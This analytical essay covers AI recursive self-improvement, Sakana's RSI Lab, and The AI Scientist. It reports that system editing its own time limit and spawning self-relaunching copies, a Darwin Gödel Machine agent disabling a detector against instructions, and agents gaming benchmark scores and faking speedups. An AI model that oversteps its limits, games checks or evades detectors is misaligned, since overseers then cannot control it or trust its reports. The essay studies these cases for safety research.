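In June 2026, Sakana AI set up a group called the RSI Lab to pursue recursive self-improvement in four phases. The lab will first build models designed for agents instead of chat, and then use them to run The AI Scientist. In the third phase, agents would write, test and verify the code of their own foundation models. The DGM's developers had left this step for later because training such models takes so much computing power. The last phase, "Democratized AI", would give countries and institutions without huge data centres the means to build their own systems.

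Sakana argues that all this can run on modest computing power if the search needs few attempts. Its examples are ShinkaEvolve, which solved optimisation problems with 150 samples, and ALE-Agent, which won a programming contest with 804 human participants. ALE-Agent is a poor example, because the announcement says it didn't win "by burning more inference" but elsewhere credits it with "massive inference-time scaling". Counting samples also leaves out the computing power needed to train the underlying models, which becomes unavoidable in the third phase. The Decoder, in *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race*, found no proof yet that self-improvement can offset the advantage of large data centres. Riethmüller was similarly doubtful in *AIs that program themselves*.

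In the announcement, Sakana acknowledges three kinds of failure so far: searches that drift from their starting conditions, changes that pass benchmarks but fail in real use, and agents that find ways around their constraints. It calls these the central engineering problem and promises verifiable safeguards and the publication of negative results.

Anthropic took a more worried view in *When AI Builds Itself*, published on 4 June. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote there that Claude was already producing more than 80% of the code merged at the company, according to Fortune (2026). They define recursive self-improvement as AI that designs and builds its own successors with little human input, which is much more demanding than rewriting a scaffold. According to EM360Tech, Anthropic warned that this could come before most institutions are ready, but did not claim that it had happened or was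 inevitable.

Fortune described the post as urging an industry-wide pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* describes it more cautiously, saying Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, Anthropic said a pause by one company would achieve little, so several leading labs would have to agree on when to stop and restart, under trusted oversight.

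If Sakana's plan worked, such an agreement would be harder to reach. A few well-funded labs can coordinate a slowdown only while self-improvement depends on the computing power they control. If a mid-sized country or a university could afford self-improvement, many more organisations would have to take part.

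## How alignment researchers and forecasters used Sakana's results

Alignment researchers have discussed The AI Scientist mostly because in 2024 it altered a time limit its developers had set, and because its successors may one day do alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Forecasters have used Sakana's results much less.

### The time-limit episode

When some experiments ran over their time limit, the first version of The AI Scientist edited the code to extend the limit instead of making them faster. In another run, it added a line that made the experiment script relaunch itself, and the copies multiplied until someone stopped them by hand. In a third, it saved a copy of the model after every training step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. The developers reported all three incidents in 2024 and wrote that bypassing their constraints had "potential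 implications for AI safety".

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the episode in *AI Finds A Way* as one of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers. They add that the system changed the limit from two hours to four, and that the code ran in a "controlled sandbox", an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Two of them, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, had worked on The AI Scientist. In 2024, however, its developers had described "minimal direct sandboxing" and urged users to add strict restrictions. The 2024 description is more credible because the developers wrote it closer to the events and it reflected badly on their set-up.

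In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) read the incidents as an early case of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will seek the same things, such as computing power, because those things help with almost any goal. He listed what the system had sought: "More compute, more storage, more copies of itself." He also called it a harmless toy example and was glad to have one. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who was reminded of EURISKO, a self-modifying program from the late 1970s, and asked how well the system had understood what it was doing.

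Others thought The AI Scientist had understood very little. The programmer Jimmy Koppel pointed out that Aider, the coding assistant inside it, works by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix. If the error is that the program ran out of time, removing the time limit is an obvious fix.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post, nostalgebraist, read the released code and found no instruction in the prompts to leave the limit alone. The released version enforces the limit from a separate program that the system can't edit, but the developers' screenshot shows a change to the experiment script, which the system was supposed to edit. The relaunching may have been a misunderstanding. The prompt stated that "we will run the command" that starts the script and required the proposed change to use that command's format, which the model may have interpreted as a requirement to include the command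 itself. The extra saved copies wasted storage without helping the experiment.

In their 2024 account, the developers wrote that they had forgotten to create a results folder for one template, and that in every run that produced a paper, the system detected the resulting error and fixed it. They listed this as a pleasant surprise. A tendency to remove whatever causes an error would explain both the new folder and the longer time limit.

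The released code is enough to reject the more dramatic versions of the story. The AI Scientist did not escape from a sandbox, because it ran with almost no sandboxing, and no one has found a rule that it broke. But the screenshots match none of the released experiment logs, and they show a kind of timer that the released code no longer has, so an earlier version of the code could have contained a warning, as nostalgebraist acknowledged.

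The code can't settle what the episode implies for future systems. Another commenter compared The AI Scientist to a junior engineer who raises a timeout to make a test pass, and thought the behaviour still counted as misaligned, whatever its cause. But the cause matters for prediction. Clearer instructions and better models should help if the system was confused, but if it had a general tendency to remove obstacles to a result, better models could become more effective at removing them. Distinguishing these explanations would require explicitly forbidding the change and seeing whether the system made it anyway. The Darwin Gödel Machine came closer to such a test when one of its agents disabled a detector against explicit instructions. That is stronger evidence of a general tendency than the time-limit change, although a search that keeps high-scoring agents can produce such an agent without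 any model planning it.

In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts Koppel's explanation and asks why it brings so little comfort. People once expected to recognise machine intelligence when a computer won at chess or held a conversation, but each achievement looked like a mere trick once they knew how it worked. Alexander thinks danger signs may be dismissed in the same way, and concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". For example, an AI system that edited its own code to remove restrictions would have sounded alarming in 2010, but when one did, it was a predictable quirk of the set-up.

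Alexander is probably right about how people react, but the Sakana case suggests that specifying better warning signs in advance would help somewhat. "Edits its own code" was a poor warning sign because it covers ordinary debugging. People would find it harder to explain away, for example, a system breaking a limit that it had demonstrably read and that was outside the files it was allowed to edit.

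### Could such systems do alignment research?

The AI Scientist also came up in an older argument about whether AI can do the research needed to make AI safe. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Gillen argued that any AI capable of useful superhuman research must pursue goals, because it has to choose actions for their effects to get around new obstacles. One commenter replied that this might not matter if people could first get enough human-level safety research from AI, and that systems like The AI Scientist, run under precautions against a misbehaving model, seemed like a way to do so.

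Gillen thought this unlikely. He expected that any system general enough to do research would already have imprecisely specified goals and would be hard to direct at a task as vague as "solve alignment properly". He said he might change his mind if models stayed at exactly the level of human researchers for two years. Even then, he expected them to achieve little more than all the graduates of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, would in a year. The commenter replied by citing a projection that, by 2030, a single developer could get 1.8 million years' worth of human work done in 2.4 months.

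A third participant, who had spent a month trying to get AI systems to do intellectual work, said papers of Sakana's quality would be "absolutely useless". The defender conceded that the current system would produce nothing revolutionary, but rated its output as sometimes close to workshop level. When the argument resumed two weeks later, a critic denied that Sakana had automated the whole workflow. People still had to choose the topic and supply example ideas, and the system's own reviewer had rejected its papers.

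The critic was right about the 2024 system. The defender's estimate of quality has held up somewhat better, since workshop reviewers later favoured one of three hand-picked papers from the second version. Dharna and colleagues also note, in the system's favour, that one of its 2024 papers proposed studying "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data, by measuring how compressible the network is. Months later, human researchers published effectively the same idea with better execution. But this was one idea among hundreds, and the system's paper measured compressibility crudely and included an invented plot.

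The defender also predicted, more specifically, that many parts of alignment research would be automatable within three years if the tasks were short, needed little computing power and had a decent measure of success. Less than two years later, Anthropic tested almost exactly that kind of task.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's judgements to learn from. This stands in for people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. The measure was the performance gap recovered:

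(trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, a student trained on correct answers scores 80%, and a student trained with the new method scores 75%, the method has closed 15 of the 20 points between the first two, for a result of 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined agent time and at a cost of about $18,000.

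The comparison overstates the agents' performance because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which partly turned the test data into practice data. Some agents worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. The best method carried over to mathematics and coding problems, but when the team tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it gained only half a point, within the noise.

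Wen and colleagues also found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing. Agents without a fixed sequence first ran experiments that needed little compute, and ran full training only if an idea looked sound. This counts against the design of the first AI Scientist, which moved every idea through the same steps.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods for small open models, and each method had about 30 minutes to run on one chip. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score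 above zero. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for the work. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not change the results. Giving each agent a different starting direction had helped in the earlier experiment, but those directions were broader than the specific proposals used here.

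The improvements may also have reduced other capabilities in ways the experiment could barely detect. Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the check for lost capability would reliably have caught only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents re-running the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

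In the final test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model with its full alignment training. Of these results, this one comes closest to AI aligning its own successor, but it depends on the audit measuring alignment well.

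*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that this dependence is the main problem. Capability research has clear measures that an automated researcher can optimize for, such as whether code passes its tests. Alignment research mostly lacks such measures, because properties like not seeking power are hard to define and score. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Some questions are conceptual and have no test, such as what it means for a system to be aligned. Automation could therefore speed up capabilities much more than alignment.

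The Anthropic results partly answer this objection. They show that agents can make progress on alignment problems that already have benchmarks, which is more than Lermen's contrast might suggest. But Chen and colleagues say their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also share the worry about speed, because serious failures may appear only in work lasting days, and each experiment would then take much longer than 30 minutes.

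Sakana's record complicates the other half of the argument. Lermen lists "the inability of a model to fake high performance" among the advantages of capability research, yet the AI CUDA Engineer's withdrawn speedups were faked performance on a capability measure. Capability research still has a weaker form of this advantage, because an outsider could expose a false speedup by timing the kernel again, while nobody can check in the same way whether a model is honest when it believes no one is looking.

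*Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. Sakana's Automated Reviewer evaluates only the finished paper, while people found the worst faults in Sakana's systems by reading code and logs. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would produce about a trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one part in 10,000 of that output, so human reading would be useful only for spot checks.

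### What forecasters took from Sakana

Within days of The AI Scientist's release, Clark (2024) made a forecast based on it in *Automated AI scientists; cyborg jellyfish; what it takes to run a cluster*. He called the system a "toy example" with papers of dubious quality, but noted that five years earlier language models could barely write a paragraph. He predicted that by summer 2026 an AI system would have produced at least one genuinely interesting research paper from start to finish.

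Clark was roughly right, though mostly because of systems other than Sakana's. An AI system produced Sakana's workshop paper from start to finish, but the result was modest and people had selected it. The more interesting results came from mathematics, where Dharna and colleagues report that AI had autonomously solved some important open problems by August 2026. Solving such a problem is harder than producing the complete paper Clark described, though not quite the same thing.

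Clark later made a much bolder forecast on a different basis. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives at least a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement will exist by the end of 2028. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he puts the chance at 30% by 2027 and argues mainly from trends in benchmarks such as SWE-bench.

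Other influential forecasts don't depend on Sakana's results either. The timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, relies mainly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and on its research engineering benchmark. In the research group Forethought's work on a software intelligence explosion, the deciding factor is how quickly returns to research effort diminish. Lermen cites neither The AI Scientist nor the Darwin Gödel Machine.

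Lermen's simple model shows why. It assumes that an AI system's research ability C grows in proportion to its current level:

dC/dt = kC

The solution is exponential growth at rate k. So the forecast depends on the size of k, and on whether it stays constant when experiments take time or good ideas become harder to find. A system that writes a passable paper shows that AI can carry out the steps of research, but provides almost no evidence about k. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides more, since its improved agents were better at making improvements, but its foundation model never changed.

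Lu and colleagues make their own forecast in the Nature paper, extrapolating from METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the length grows about 3.3-fold each year and almost 11-fold over two years. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time.

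The trend is a reasonable basis for expecting later systems to run longer experiments with fewer coding failures, but a weaker one for expecting better research. Most of METR's tasks have clear success criteria, whereas a research project can finish without a coding error and still test the wrong thing. A 50% success rate is also less useful when it is hard to tell which attempts succeeded. The doubling time comes from METR's data, so Sakana's papers add no independent support for it.

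Anthropic's two experiments are more useful to forecasters because agents and people worked on the same problems. Chen and colleagues also put model fees at about $4 an hour per agent, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. But both experiments used problems that a computer can score, so they don't show how much agents would speed up AI research as a whole.
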